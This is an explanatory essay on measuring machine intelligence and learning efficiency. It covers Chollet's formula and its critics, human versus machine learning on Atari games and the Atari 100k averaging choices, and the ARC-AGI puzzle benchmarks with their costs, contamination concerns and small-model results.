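Nobody would choose that language, but a much smaller change also affects the score. If every program needed an extra 1,000 bits, Novice's difficulty would rise from 500/1,000 to 1,500/2,000. Its values for priors and experience would halve, because the extra bits cancel out in the subtractions but double the length of the solution. Novice's score would rise from 1.25 to 3.75. Gurevich agrees that an evaluator could, in principle, choose one language with as little built-in information as possible and always use it. But he thinks the mathematics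 works better as inspiration, and that the rest of the approach doesn't depend on it.

Chollet presents the formula as one useful definition among many and expects researchers to work with a computable approximation. Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues built one, the g-index, in *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence* (2021). They had language models write programs as diagrams, with boxes for operations and arrows for the flow of data. Two diagrams can be compared directly, so the distance $\Omega$ from a correct program to the nearest training program, on a scale from 0 to 1, could stand in for generalization difficulty.

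They measured experience as the logarithm of the computing power multiplied by the training time. They set priors to a constant, even though they count previously learned weights as priors and tested pretrained versions of GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. The test tasks were also very close to the training tasks, with an average distance of 0.09.

The g-index was meant to make it harder for a system to raise its score by using more training resources, but its exponential terms give skill a lot of weight. Suppose a system trains in one domain, priors are ignored, and the training run uses a million teraFLOPs (a teraFLOP is a trillion arithmetic operations). If using ten times as much computing raised performance on a task from 0.8 to 0.9, the task's contribution to the score would rise by about 70%. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues chose the formula's constants from trends in their experiments, and different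 constants could reverse this result.

Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, doubts that better approximations would be enough. He calls both Chollet's formula and Legg and Hutter's "highly subjective" because they judge software separately from the machine that runs it and the world it acts in, even though how simple a program is depends on what interprets it. He instead defines one whole system as more adaptable than another if it can complete all the same tasks and some others. This definition avoids the choice of weights, but it can't rank two systems when each can do something the other can't.

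### The evaluator's choices

The values an evaluator assigns to tasks can decide which system ranks higher. Suppose one system scores 2 on language tasks and 1 on spatial tasks, and a second scores 1 and 1.8. With equal values, their averages are 1.5 and 1.4. If the evaluator doubles the value of spatial tasks, the averages become 2 and 2.3, and the second system ranks higher. Chollet accepts that preferring one scope to another is "entirely subjective".

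In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) rates the skill-acquisition definition highly for testability because it comes with Chollet's own benchmark, the ARC puzzles, but notes that the benchmark's creators keep substantial control over its tasks and revisions. The definition may also end up measuring aptitude for one kind of puzzle. Defenders answer that the puzzles are varied and easy for people, so failing them reveals a real gap, and Aguilera Briones finds this reasonable. The objection applies more to the benchmark than to the formula, which works with any scope. But the definition's testability also comes from the benchmark, so it can't easily keep that advantage and avoid the objection.

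Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects that taking humans as the reference makes the definition anthropocentric, which Chollet openly accepts. Chen also objects that children learn better than adults, so defining intelligence as learning efficiency would mean that people become less intelligent as they age. This is less absurd than it sounds, since Cattell thought that fluid ability declines after adolescence. Chen further argues that the definition would rank AI far above people, because AI can memorize hundreds of thousands of items in a short time. But the formula counts information, not time, so memorizing quickly does not raise the score. Chen also says that the formula assumes unlimited data, but using a larger amount of relevant data lowers the score.

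Gurevich asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant whether the formula measures intelligence at all, and Valiant replied by asking what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model corresponds to. Valiant doubts that any model could match the word "intelligence", because people use it so broadly. Chollet doesn't claim to have captured everything the word means, but he says that a benchmark should establish how well its scores predict success on real tasks.

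In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that such benchmarks fail this test. In their charts, models with higher ARC scores don't reliably do better in LMArena, which ranks models by people's preferences, or on practical tasks such as answering questions. They would drop the idea of an underlying intelligence and measure performance over a broad range of tasks. This is a fair criticism of using ARC scores to choose a model for everyday work, but weaker evidence against measuring intelligence by learning efficiency, because a model can do well on familiar work without learning efficiently. Their approach also requires someone to decide which tasks to include and how much each should count.

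### Computing, time, energy and risk

The only resource in the main formula is information. A learner that searches for a year on a thousand computers gets the same score as one that finishes in a second on a laptop, if both use the same information to reach the same skill. Chollet left out computing, time, energy and risk because he thought focusing on information efficiency would advance research the most. He adds that information efficiency is often a proxy for energy and risk efficiency, since an animal that learns from fewer attempts uses less energy and faces less danger. He suggests that others could add terms for the omitted factors where they matter.

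*Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) measured learning per dollar. Models played chess and small-board versions of Go and Hex. Their weights stayed fixed, but after each round a model could revise a collection of notes, strategies and small programs to use in later games. Plasticity is the model's improvement in separate test games divided by the cost of its practice and revisions. Subtracting the starting score means a model gets no credit for skill it already had, although its existing knowledge may still help it improve.

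OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gained the most per dollar across the three games, at 298 percentage points per 1,000 dollars, a rate calculated from much smaller sums. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gained 57 points per 1,000 dollars but reached the highest level of skill. In the harder version of chess, the two models improved by about the same amount, Sol from almost 0% to 36.9% and Fable from 37.5% to 73.3%.

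These figures measure each model's progress toward its own plateau, up to 90% of its estimated improvement. That resembles Chollet's version for optimal skill, but it breaks his rule that systems should be compared at one level all of them can reach. Sol may be the cheaper learner up to 35% but never reach 70%, however much is spent. The figures also depend on what companies charge, so if OpenAI halved its prices, Sol's plasticity would double without any change in how it learned.

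The results also depended on the choice of tasks. Singh and colleagues ran a similar experiment with NetHack, a long dungeon-exploration game, and had the models work inside their makers' own coding tools. Sol's average score fell from about 570 to 420, while Claude Opus 5.5's rose from about 2,000 to 6,000.

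## Humans and machines learning the same Atari games

Chollet recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. People and machines rarely have them, but researchers can at least give both the same task and measure how long each practises. Since 2015 the usual tasks have been games for the Atari 2600, an early home console.

In 2015 DeepMind published the deep Q-network (DQN), a program that learned 49 Atari games from the screen's pixels and the score. DQN's neural network estimates how much future reward each possible action will bring, and the program mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. DeepMind trained a new network for each game, and DQN matched or beat a professional games tester on 29 of them. The tester had practised each game for about two hours, while Lake, Ullman and colleagues noted in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) that DQN had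 played each for about 924 hours, or 38 days without a break. DQN also stored its past play and trained on each frame about eight more times.

### Learning Frostbite

DQN did especially badly at Frostbite. The player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes while avoiding birds, bears and the water, and then has to get inside before time runs out. The tester averaged 4,335 points, while random play earns about 66, or 1.5% of that. After 924 hours, DQN still had less than 10% of the tester's score. Two improved versions reached 83% and 96%, but the first of these was below 3.5% after two hours, the tester's practice time, and had reached only 19% after 116 hours and 46% after 231.

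Two of the paper's authors tried the game after watching about two minutes of expert play on YouTube. One scored 3,520 after roughly five minutes of practice and 7,810 after 15. The other scored 4,060 after five minutes and 6,710 within 20. These were single sessions by two people writing a paper about the game, so they are weak evidence about how fast a typical person learns.

In *Human Learning in Atari*, Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017) ran a larger test with 127 people recruited online, each assigned a game they had never played: 71 to Frostbite, 18 to Venture, and 19 each to Amidar and Stargunner. The researchers told the players which keys to use, and the players had to work out the rest during at least 15 minutes of play. The researchers compared the players' scores with published scores for Double DQN, an improved DQN that eventually beats people at Amidar and Stargunner but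 not at Frostbite or Venture.

People outscored random play within the first minute. In all four games, they passed Double DQN's score after 115 hours of play within a few minutes of starting. They reached the tester's level within 15 minutes in every game except Amidar.

The charts somewhat overstate how well the human players did, because they show each player's best score so far, which can rise through luck alone, while the tester's score is an average over many games. But luck is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 115 hours and a few minutes.

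Tsividis and colleagues then looked for the source of this speed by changing what new Frostbite players saw before or during their first game.

| Condition | Players | Average score in first game |
|---|---|---|
| Normal game | 71 | 356 |
| Blurred birds, fish, crabs and clams | 63 | 417 |
| Instruction manual beforehand | 72 | 1,848 |
| Video of a good player beforehand (86 seconds) | 72 | 1,144 |

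Blurring the animals made no significant difference. The manual and the video both helped a lot. Players without them needed about five minutes to reach 1,000 points. Tsividis and colleagues think people quickly build a model of a game's rules, so anything that reveals the rules speeds up their learning. Players who watched the video might have copied what they saw, but those who read the manual had no play to copy. They did have to be able to read, which DQN can't do.

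### Two hours of play for machines

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh et al., 2019) introduced Atari 100k, a test that gives machines about as much practice as the human tester had. It covers 26 games and allows 100,000 actions in each. Each action lasts four frames, and the games run at 60 frames a second, so a machine gets 111 minutes of play per game.

The games use very different scales. The tester scored about 30 in Breakout and about 30,000 in Hero. Researchers therefore convert the points into a human-normalized score, which Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* used to present DQN's results:

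$$\text{human-normalized score} = \frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}$$

The normalized score is 0 for random play and 1 for the human tester. In Frostbite, random play earns 65 points and the tester earned 4,335, so an agent that gets 296 has a normalized score of (296 − 65) / (4,335 − 65), or 0.05. In Breakout, random play earns 1.7 points and the tester earned 30.5, so if the same agent gets 414, its normalized score is 14.3.

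"Human level" here means the score of one professional after two hours of practice. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still takes its human scores for all 26 games from the 2015 work, and those scores are well below what people can achieve. According to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), some agents with no two-hour limit average more than 100 times the human level but still score far below human world records.

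Because Atari 100k measures skill after a fixed amount of practice, it can rank agents differently from sample efficiency when their learning curves cross.

The Frostbite and Breakout results above are from EfficientZero, which Ye, Liu and colleagues presented in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021). It learns to predict the consequences of its actions and searches through possible continuations before acting. It was the first agent to beat the tester on both mean and median score after two hours of play, with a mean of 1.94 and a median of 1.09. DQN scored a mean of 2.20 and a median of 0.96 on the same games after 500 times as much play.

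Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, got similar results without search. Their agent, BBF, uses a much larger network than DQN and learns far more from each action. It updates its network eight times per action, while DQN made one update every four actions. So many updates can make a network fit its early experience too closely, so BBF partly resets its weights at regular intervals. Training on one game took 10 hours on half of a graphics processor (GPU), while EfficientZero needed four GPUs and about 512 processor cores for 8.5 hours. Atari 100k counts only actions in the game, so it does not measure this difference in computing resources.

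Later agents have not clearly surpassed these two. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) named EfficientZero V2, a 2024 successor, as the state of the art. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (November 2026), Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox combined five BBF networks and averaged their estimates, making two updates per action instead of eight to save computing. The combined agent scored 0.96 on the interquartile mean, a kind of average explained below, compared with 0.84 for a single BBF network under the same conditions. The 0.96 is one of the best recent results, but it is below the 1.045 that BBF achieved in 2023 with eight updates. Feigenbaum and colleagues expect their agent to improve with more updates too, but it already takes about eight times as much computing as BBF.

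### How the choice of average changes the ranking

A mean over 26 games can depend heavily on one of them. Breakout alone contributes 0.55 of EfficientZero's mean of about 1.94, and the mean over the other 25 games is about 1.45. The median avoids this problem, but an agent's scores could drop to zero on nearly half the games without changing it.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend the interquartile mean instead. It pools every training run on every game, discards the highest and lowest quarters, and averages the rest. Schwarzer and colleagues report all three averages for several agents, including two earlier ones called SPR and IRIS:

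| Agent | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean | Games above the tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | 0.616 | 0.396 | 0.337 | 6 |
| IRIS | 1.046 | 0.289 | 0.501 | 9 |
| EfficientZero | 1.945 | 1.116 | 1.020 | 14 |
| BBF | 2.247 | 0.917 | 1.045 | 12 |

BBF leads on the mean and the interquartile mean, and EfficientZero leads on the median. With 26 games, the median is halfway between the 13th and 14th best scores. Both of those scores are above 1 for EfficientZero, which beats the tester on 14 games, and below 1 for BBF, which beats the tester on only 12. IRIS and SPR also swap places when ranked by the median. The rankings differ even more in *DyMoDreamer* (2025), where an agent called DIAMOND ranks second of six by mean, at 146% of human level, and last by median, at 37%.

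A single game can also move the median noticeably. Ye and colleagues' table gives EfficientZero a median of 1.090, compared with 1.116 in the table above. The two sets of results differ only in the score for Q*bert, which is 13,782 in one and about 14,449 in the other.

BBF's lead over EfficientZero on the interquartile mean is too small to be strong evidence that it performs better. The EfficientZero figure comes from three runs per game, and *MINT* (2026) recalculated BBF's interquartile mean as 1.034 from the released scores. Agarwal and colleagues trained five older agents 100 times each and found that medians were still quite uncertain after 50 runs, though most papers on Atari 100k had used three or five. The interquartile mean was more stable.

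The interquartile mean can hide complete failures because it discards the lowest quarter of runs. In the detective game Private Eye, BBF averaged 41 points and the human tester 69,571. Schwarzer and colleagues note that no agent had reached human level on all 26 games without far more than two hours of play.

### Removing familiar cues from a game

None of these scores account for what the human tester already knew. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tried to measure how much such knowledge helps. They built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, picks up a key and takes it to a door. They then changed its appearance or controls to make particular kinds of prior knowledge useless, while keeping the layout and the shortest solution the same. A new group of 120 people played each version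 without being told the goal.

| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects replaced by plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading objects, such as ice creams in place of spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Same background, and every platform looks different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
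| Plain blocks hidden among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues hidden | 20 | 40 |

The time rose to about three minutes when the game was turned on its side, so that things fell sideways, or when the arrow keys were reversed. So many people gave up on the version with every visual cue hidden that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. The 20-minute average probably understates the difficulty if it leaves out the people who quit.

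Players lost some time when they couldn't tell what the objects were, and much more when they couldn't tell where the objects were. In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When plain blocks replaced the objects, only 42 of 120 did, but players could still see where to look. The decoys removed that clue too. Dubey and colleagues point out that babies have a basic notion of objects by about two months, long before they can quickly recognise particular ones. That early notion is part of the Core Knowledge that Chollet's tests allow. A test that assumes only Core Knowledge would exclude knowledge of keys and ladders but keep the kind of prior that helped these players most.

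The plain blocks affected how people played, but hiding the animals' identities in the blurred version of Frostbite made no detectable difference. One possible reason is that knowing about real birds helps little in a game where birds push the player, whereas knowing what a key is for helps a player find the door. The Frostbite players could also still recognise the ice, water and igloo. Their first-game scores varied widely, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

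The full game was too hard for the learning programs available in 2018, so Dubey and colleagues tested a program on smaller games. These games gave no reward until the end, so the researchers gave the program an added incentive to explore. Hiding the objects' meanings, adding decoys or disguising the platforms made no significant difference to its performance, but making similar things look different nearly doubled the average number of actions it needed. The researchers attribute this to the design of its network, which processes every part of an image in the same way and so builds in a prior, or assumption, that things that look alike behave alike. The averages include only runs in which the program finished the game.

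In one of the small games, 40 people needed about 3,000 actions to finish. Another 40 needed about 6,500 when the objects and surfaces had unfamiliar textures. The program needed about 4 million actions for either version, so changing the textures cut the human advantage from roughly 1,300-fold to 600-fold.

Hiding all the visual cues in the larger game slowed people down by a factor of about 11. If the same factor applied to the small game, people would need around 33,000 actions, still less than a hundredth of the program's total. This rough extrapolation suggests that visual cues accounted for much, but not all, of the human advantage over that program. Players without the cues still knew how gravity and arrow keys work and that games have goals. Agents have also become much more efficient since 2018.

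### Equal time and unequal starts

An adult who tries a new Atari game has had years of practice at seeing, handling objects and working out what other people want, and has often played other games. Agents like DQN and BBF start with an untrained network. Giving both two hours of play equalizes their practice at the game, but not what they knew beforehand. If the person learns faster, the cause could be a better way of learning, a better starting point, or both.

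The agents benefit from their developers' experience. Researchers who repeatedly test designs on the same 26 games can tune them to those games, even if each new network starts untrained. Schwarzer and colleagues checked for this by running BBF on 29 other Atari games. Both BBF and DQN scored lower on these than on the original 26, but most of BBF's design choices helped even more on the new games. This is good evidence that the design wasn't tuned only to the original 26, though it could still be specialised for Atari.

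Giving the machine relevant experience can make the starting points more equal. Lake and colleagues describe a program called Actor-Mimic, which first learned 13 games by imitating expert networks, with about 18.5 hours of play per game. It could then reach some scores on new games after one or two million frames (roughly 5–9 hours of play) instead of four or five million (roughly 19–23 hours). Lake and colleagues found informally that people could reach the same scores in a few minutes. The starting points were still unequal, though, because learning 13 Atari games is not equivalent to the experience a person gains in childhood.

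Tsividis and colleagues compared how fast people and Double DQN improved from the same score, which excludes the period when Double DQN is still learning to interpret the screen. But two players with the same score may have different knowledge of the game, and one may be about to learn a rule that the other had from the start.

If researchers could give humans and machines exactly the same prior knowledge, any remaining difference in learning speed would come from how they learn. Such a comparison would help engineers decide whether to improve a system's learning method or its starting knowledge. It would also prevent developers from getting a good result through preparation that the test doesn't count.

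Equalizing priors also has drawbacks. Lake and colleagues accept that people start with much more knowledge, but think this supports their argument. They argue that people learn quickly because they can build on ideas about objects, physics and other minds, and that machines will need something similar, wherever it comes from. A test that makes such knowledge useless can't measure how well a learner applies it. It is also less like ordinary life, where, for example, keys usually open doors. An employer who wants to know how soon a new worker or AI system will be useful should let each use everything it knows.

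Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. Dubey and colleagues made a small game with a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in the empty space between them. All 30 human players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. To equalize priors, a researcher therefore has to know which knowledge will help and which will mislead. One alternative is to use new games without familiar objects such as keys, as ARC-AGI-3 does.

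## ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2: learning a rule from a few examples

Before the ARC series turned to games, it tested learning with grids of coloured cells that contain no familiar objects. Chollet published the first test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI-1), in 2019 alongside his formula. ARC Prize released a harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025.

### One puzzle, step by step

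Each puzzle usually has two to five pairs of grids. A grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver then sees one more input grid and has to build its output, including choosing the grid's size. A try fails if any cell is wrong. Chollet originally allowed three tries, and ARC Prize now allows two.

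In one of Chollet's examples, a red object moves towards a blue one. A simplified version might go like this:

- **First pair:** A red bar is to the left of a blue square, with three empty cells between them. In the second grid, the bar has moved three cells to the right and touches the square.
- **Second pair:** The bar is above the square, with five empty cells between them. In the second grid, it has moved down five cells.
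- **Test:** The bar is below the square, with two empty cells between them.

"Move the bar three cells right" fits the first pair but not the second. "Move right if the square is to the right, and otherwise move down" fits both pairs, but in the test it moves the bar away from the square. "Move towards the square until they touch" also fits both pairs, and in the test it correctly moves the bar up two cells. A solver can therefore find a rule that fits every example and still fail the test, a gap described by Chollet's term for generalization difficulty.

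### What the puzzles assume

To solve this puzzle, a person has to see the bar and the square as objects and expect one to stop when it meets the other. Both ideas are part of Core Knowledge, which Chollet's tests allow solvers to use. In other puzzles the solver has to count objects, complete a symmetrical pattern, clear away noise or work out what is inside a border. Chollet kept quantities below about ten. He thinks solvers may not strictly need the idea of a goal, because the grids are still, but it helps people to see some pairs of grids as the start and end of a purposeful action.

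Nobody knows exactly what knowledge people are born with, which Chollet lists among ARC's weaknesses. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) notes that later research has expanded Core Knowledge to six systems. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) argues that the knowledge involved is very open-ended, since even recognising an object can depend on the rest of the grid. It also objects that ARC does not systematically test whether a solver can apply the same concept elsewhere. For example, a system that solves one puzzle about inside and outside might fail another.

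### Human testing and hidden puzzles

The original evidence that people could solve the puzzles was limited. For each puzzle, at least one of three people with high IQs had found the answer. Two people later scored 97% and 98% on the hidden puzzles used in competitions.

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger study for the second test. The researchers paid 407 people to try candidate puzzles on computers in a conference room. The participants solved 62% of the test grids they attempted, and a successful solution took a median of 2.2 minutes. The researchers kept a puzzle only if at least two people had solved some part of it within two attempts.

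On the puzzles in the final selection, people succeeded on 66% of the test grids they tried, or 75% when each puzzle counts equally. Every puzzle was solved by at least two people, so ARC Prize describes the test as fully solvable by humans. This is true of the group, but a participant performing at the average rate would have missed the 85% target that ARC Prize set for machines.

The participants' results had no clear relationship with their jobs, their programming skills or their experience with mathematics or puzzles. This is reasonable evidence that the puzzles need no specialist knowledge, though the participants still had an adult's experience of shapes and patterns.

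Chollet published 800 of the original 1,000 puzzles and kept 200 back so that developers couldn't prepare answers to them. ARC-AGI-2 has two hidden sets of 120 puzzles each. ARC Prize uses the "semi-private" set to test commercial models, which requires sending the puzzles to the companies' servers, where they could leak. It uses the private set to determine the final competition scores.

Scores can also reveal information about hidden puzzles. Four competitions between 2020 and 2024 used the same 100 puzzles and gave out about 10,000 scores. A team could gradually adapt its program to these puzzles without seeing them, by making changes and checking whether the score rose.

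### What an ARC score measures

Chollet's formula divides generalization difficulty by the sum of priors and experience. ARC controls these terms unevenly:

| Quantity | How ARC treats it |
|---|---|
| Required skill | Fixed: every cell must be correct |
| Examples of the new rule | Fixed: every solver gets the same few pairs |
| Priors | Assumes Core Knowledge, but doesn't measure what else a solver knows |
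| Practice before the test | Not measured |
| Generalization difficulty | Not measured |

Chollet hoped to estimate each puzzle's difficulty from how well people did on it. Without that estimate, an ARC score is only the share of puzzles a system solves after a fixed number of examples. This makes it a point on a learning curve, like a score on Atari 100k.

In 2019 Chollet suggested another format, which neither ARC-AGI-1 nor ARC-AGI-2 uses, that would be closer to his definition of intelligence. The solver could keep requesting new test grids for the same rule, with feedback on each answer, until it was reliably correct. Its score would depend on how much feedback it needed.

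### From 20% to 91%

The program that won the first competition, in 2020, scored about 20% on ARC-AGI-1's private set. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it searched by brute force through combinations of hand-written operations. Other entries used similar methods, and all the entries together solved 49% of the hidden puzzles. Chollet and colleagues concluded that nearly half the test might be solvable by exhaustive search, which depends more on computing speed than on an ability to learn.

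Progress was then slow. The best score was still around 34% in early 2024, even though developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold since 2020. The winning team in the 2024 competition reached 53.5% with test-time training, which means training a model further on each new puzzle's examples before it answers.

In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private set. With much more computing it scored 88%, exceeding the nominal human baseline for the first time. The version OpenAI later released was weaker, scoring 53% at its medium setting.

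ARC-AGI-2 was meant to be harder to solve by brute force. Its puzzles combine several rules or make each step depend on the last. One requires the solver to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit each into a hole of the same shape. The released o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 but 3% on ARC-AGI-2, and the 2020 winner scored 17% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private set but 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues treat scores below 5% as probable noise.

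NVARC, a team from the chip company NVIDIA, won the first ARC-AGI-2 competition in 2025 with a score of 24.03%. Commercial models improved faster. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

On 4 December 2026, ARC Prize announced the results of the second competition. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen's entry, Fields Model, won with 91.25% on the private set, and that three other teams passed 85%. All the winning systems can run offline.

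Entrants had 12 hours and four graphics processors to solve 240 puzzles, according to *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes another team's system. That is three minutes per puzzle, about the time a person takes. The 2026 winners therefore can't have reached their scores through the kind of spending o3 needed in 2024.

### Cost per task

Companies don't usually disclose how much data or computing they used to train a model, but ARC Prize can record what it costs to run one on a puzzle. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against this cost and calls the relationship a key measure of efficiency. The figures below come from Chollet and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025* and a post by ARC Prize (2025).

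| System | Test | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, less computing | ARC-AGI-1 | 76% | $200 |
| o3 preview, more computing | ARC-AGI-1 | 88% | $20,000 |
| NVARC | ARC-AGI-2 | 24% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-2 | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | ARC-AGI-2 | 54% | $31 |

Spending a hundred times as much on o3 raised its score by 12 percentage points. The company Poetiq raised Gemini's score by 23 points, at 38 times the cost, with software that has the model repeatedly check and revise its work. For comparison, payments to participants in the human study come to roughly $10 to $15 for each correct test grid.

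Reporting the cost makes it easy to spot a system that succeeds by trying an enormous number of possibilities. But cost efficiency differs from the efficiency that Chollet's main formula measures. The two versions of o3 saw the same examples, and thinking about them for longer adds no experience in his sense.

Cost per task also leaves out training. Suppose a company spends $1.2 million on practice puzzles and training, and its model attempts 120 hidden puzzles at 20 cents each. The leaderboard would show a cost of $0.20 per puzzle, but the full cost would be just over $10,000. The company could fairly spread the training cost over later uses of the model, but the more specialised the training, the fewer such uses there are likely to be.

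### Practising for puzzles nobody has seen

Chollet wanted a test that nobody could practise for, so he chose puzzles that he thought would be hard to generate automatically. This turned out to be wrong. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple way to prepare a model:

1. Ask the model to invent more puzzles like the public ones.
2. Have it solve them.
3. Use a reliable checker to find the correct solutions.
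4. Train the model on the reasoning that produced them, and repeat.

Developers can generate millions of practice puzzles, and some of the hidden test puzzles may closely resemble them, even though the test puzzles remain secret. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* describes using symmetries and other pattern generators to make more than 2.3 million puzzles for a model of about 200 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). NVIDIA credits NVARC's 2025 win to synthetic data, test-time training and disciplined engineering.

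ARC Prize found a sign that Google's Gemini 3 was familiar with the test. It gave the model each puzzle as a grid of numbers, without mentioning ARC or explaining which colour each number stood for. In its reasoning, the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which both match ARC's colour code. A model that picked two different colours at random from the ten would get both right about once in 90 tries.

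The colour code is public, so Gemini could have picked it up from web pages about ARC. The evidence shows that Gemini's training data included ARC material, but not that Google trained it on ARC-like puzzles. ARC Prize believes such exposure is helping models solve the tests, "either incidentally or intentionally", and says it can't tell how much.

ARC scores don't account for how much a system practised on similar puzzles beforehand, which weakens the claim that ARC measures efficiency. Suppose two systems solve a hidden puzzle from the same three examples, but one has already practised on 50 puzzles with nearly the same rule. Both get equal credit on ARC. Chollet's formula would give the practised system a lower score, but calculating how much lower would require knowing its training data.

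The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* goes further and argues that the contest has produced specialised puzzle-solvers instead of general intelligence. ARC Prize partly disagrees. It thinks reasoning models, unlike earlier language models, can adapt to tasks fairly different from those they were trained on, but only in fields their training covered well. Both views imply that a high score is weak evidence of how the model would handle an unfamiliar kind of problem.

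In December 2025, ARC Prize expected engineering to close most of the remaining accuracy gap on these tests, but thought that closing the efficiency gap would need new scientific ideas. A year later, four teams had closed the accuracy gap.

### Small systems trained from scratch

Studying systems that start with untrained weights avoids the problem of unknown training data. CompressARC, which *ARC Prize 2025* describes, goes furthest, with no pretraining and no practice puzzles. For each puzzle, it trains a new network on that puzzle alone to find the shortest description of the grids. The idea is that a short description has probably captured the rule, although Chollet warned that the simplest rule that fits the examples may fail on the test.

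The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, also uses no general pretraining. It drafts an answer, then improves it in up to 16 rounds. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, by Vakde, describes a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that trains on about 1,000 ARC puzzles, including the example pairs from the test puzzles but not the answers to those puzzles.

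Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a larger transformer from September 2026. Its designers kept the two-dimensional layout of the grids and added altered copies of the training examples.

| System | Parameters | Training data | Computing | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | The puzzle it is solving | 20 minutes per puzzle on a gaming graphics card | 20% | 4% |
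| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | No general pretraining | Up to 16 rounds of improvement per answer | 45% | 8% |
| Vakde's transformer | "Small" | About 1,000 ARC puzzles | 1.5 hours on a gaming graphics card | 44% | 7% |
| Cognizant's transformer | 75 million | ARC puzzles and altered copies | Just over 4 hours on one data-centre processor | 76% | 17% |
| NVARC | 4 billion | Includes many synthetic puzzles | $0.20 per task when solving | | 24% |

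The scores are not strictly comparable. Vakde's and Cognizant's ARC-AGI-1 results are for the public evaluation puzzles, while NVARC's score is for the private set. Chollet and colleagues say the public puzzles are generally easier than the private ones. Developers can also see the public answers and choose designs that happen to suit those puzzles.

Even so, ARC-AGI-1 doesn't require a huge model or training on most of what people have written. After an afternoon of training, Cognizant's network matched the score of o3's cheaper preview, at least on easier puzzles.

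Which system is most efficient depends on the resource being measured. CompressARC uses by far the least data, but at 20 minutes per puzzle, it would need more than five days for the 400 public evaluation puzzles. Cognizant's model finishes training and answering in about four hours, though on a much faster processor. The choice also depends on the target score. CompressARC is the most data-efficient system in the table if 20% is enough, but it offers no way to reach 76%.

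"From scratch" also describes only the network's weights. The designers still supply knowledge when they decide that a rotated or recoloured puzzle should count as the same puzzle. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents an extreme case, AlexNot, which has no neural network. It searches for short programs that reproduce the grids, guided by pattern-matchers based on Core Knowledge. AlexNot solves 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation set for $0.000035 per task. It costs so little partly because people had already put the useful priors into the code.

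Chollet would not regard this as cheating, since he recommended building Core Knowledge into ARC solvers. But it is hard to check that designers have added only Core Knowledge, and not shortcuts they learned from years of studying the puzzles.

Vakde argues that ARC is still a useful test of data efficiency if one excludes language models, large synthetic datasets and systems with much built-in human knowledge. Scores from the 2026 competition support this. According to Faisal, a model with 76 million parameters trained from scratch reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard, far below the winner's 91.25% on the private set. A contest with a fixed training set would leave room for improvement and come closer to measuring what Chollet intended.

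### Are the puzzles a test of vision?

People see an ARC puzzle as a picture, but language models usually receive it as rows of numbers. In a grid with 30 columns, two cells that touch vertically are about 30 numbers apart in the text. A model might therefore fail the puzzle with the red bar because it has trouble telling that the bar is above the square, even if it could easily learn the rule.

Hu (2026) argues in *ARC Is a Vision Problem* that visual priors are crucial, including the assumptions that nearby cells are related and that a shape stays the same when it moves or changes size. Hu's system places each grid on a larger canvas and processes it like a photograph. It trains from scratch on ARC puzzles alone, then trains further on each new puzzle's examples. Cognizant's decision to preserve the grids' layout fits this argument.

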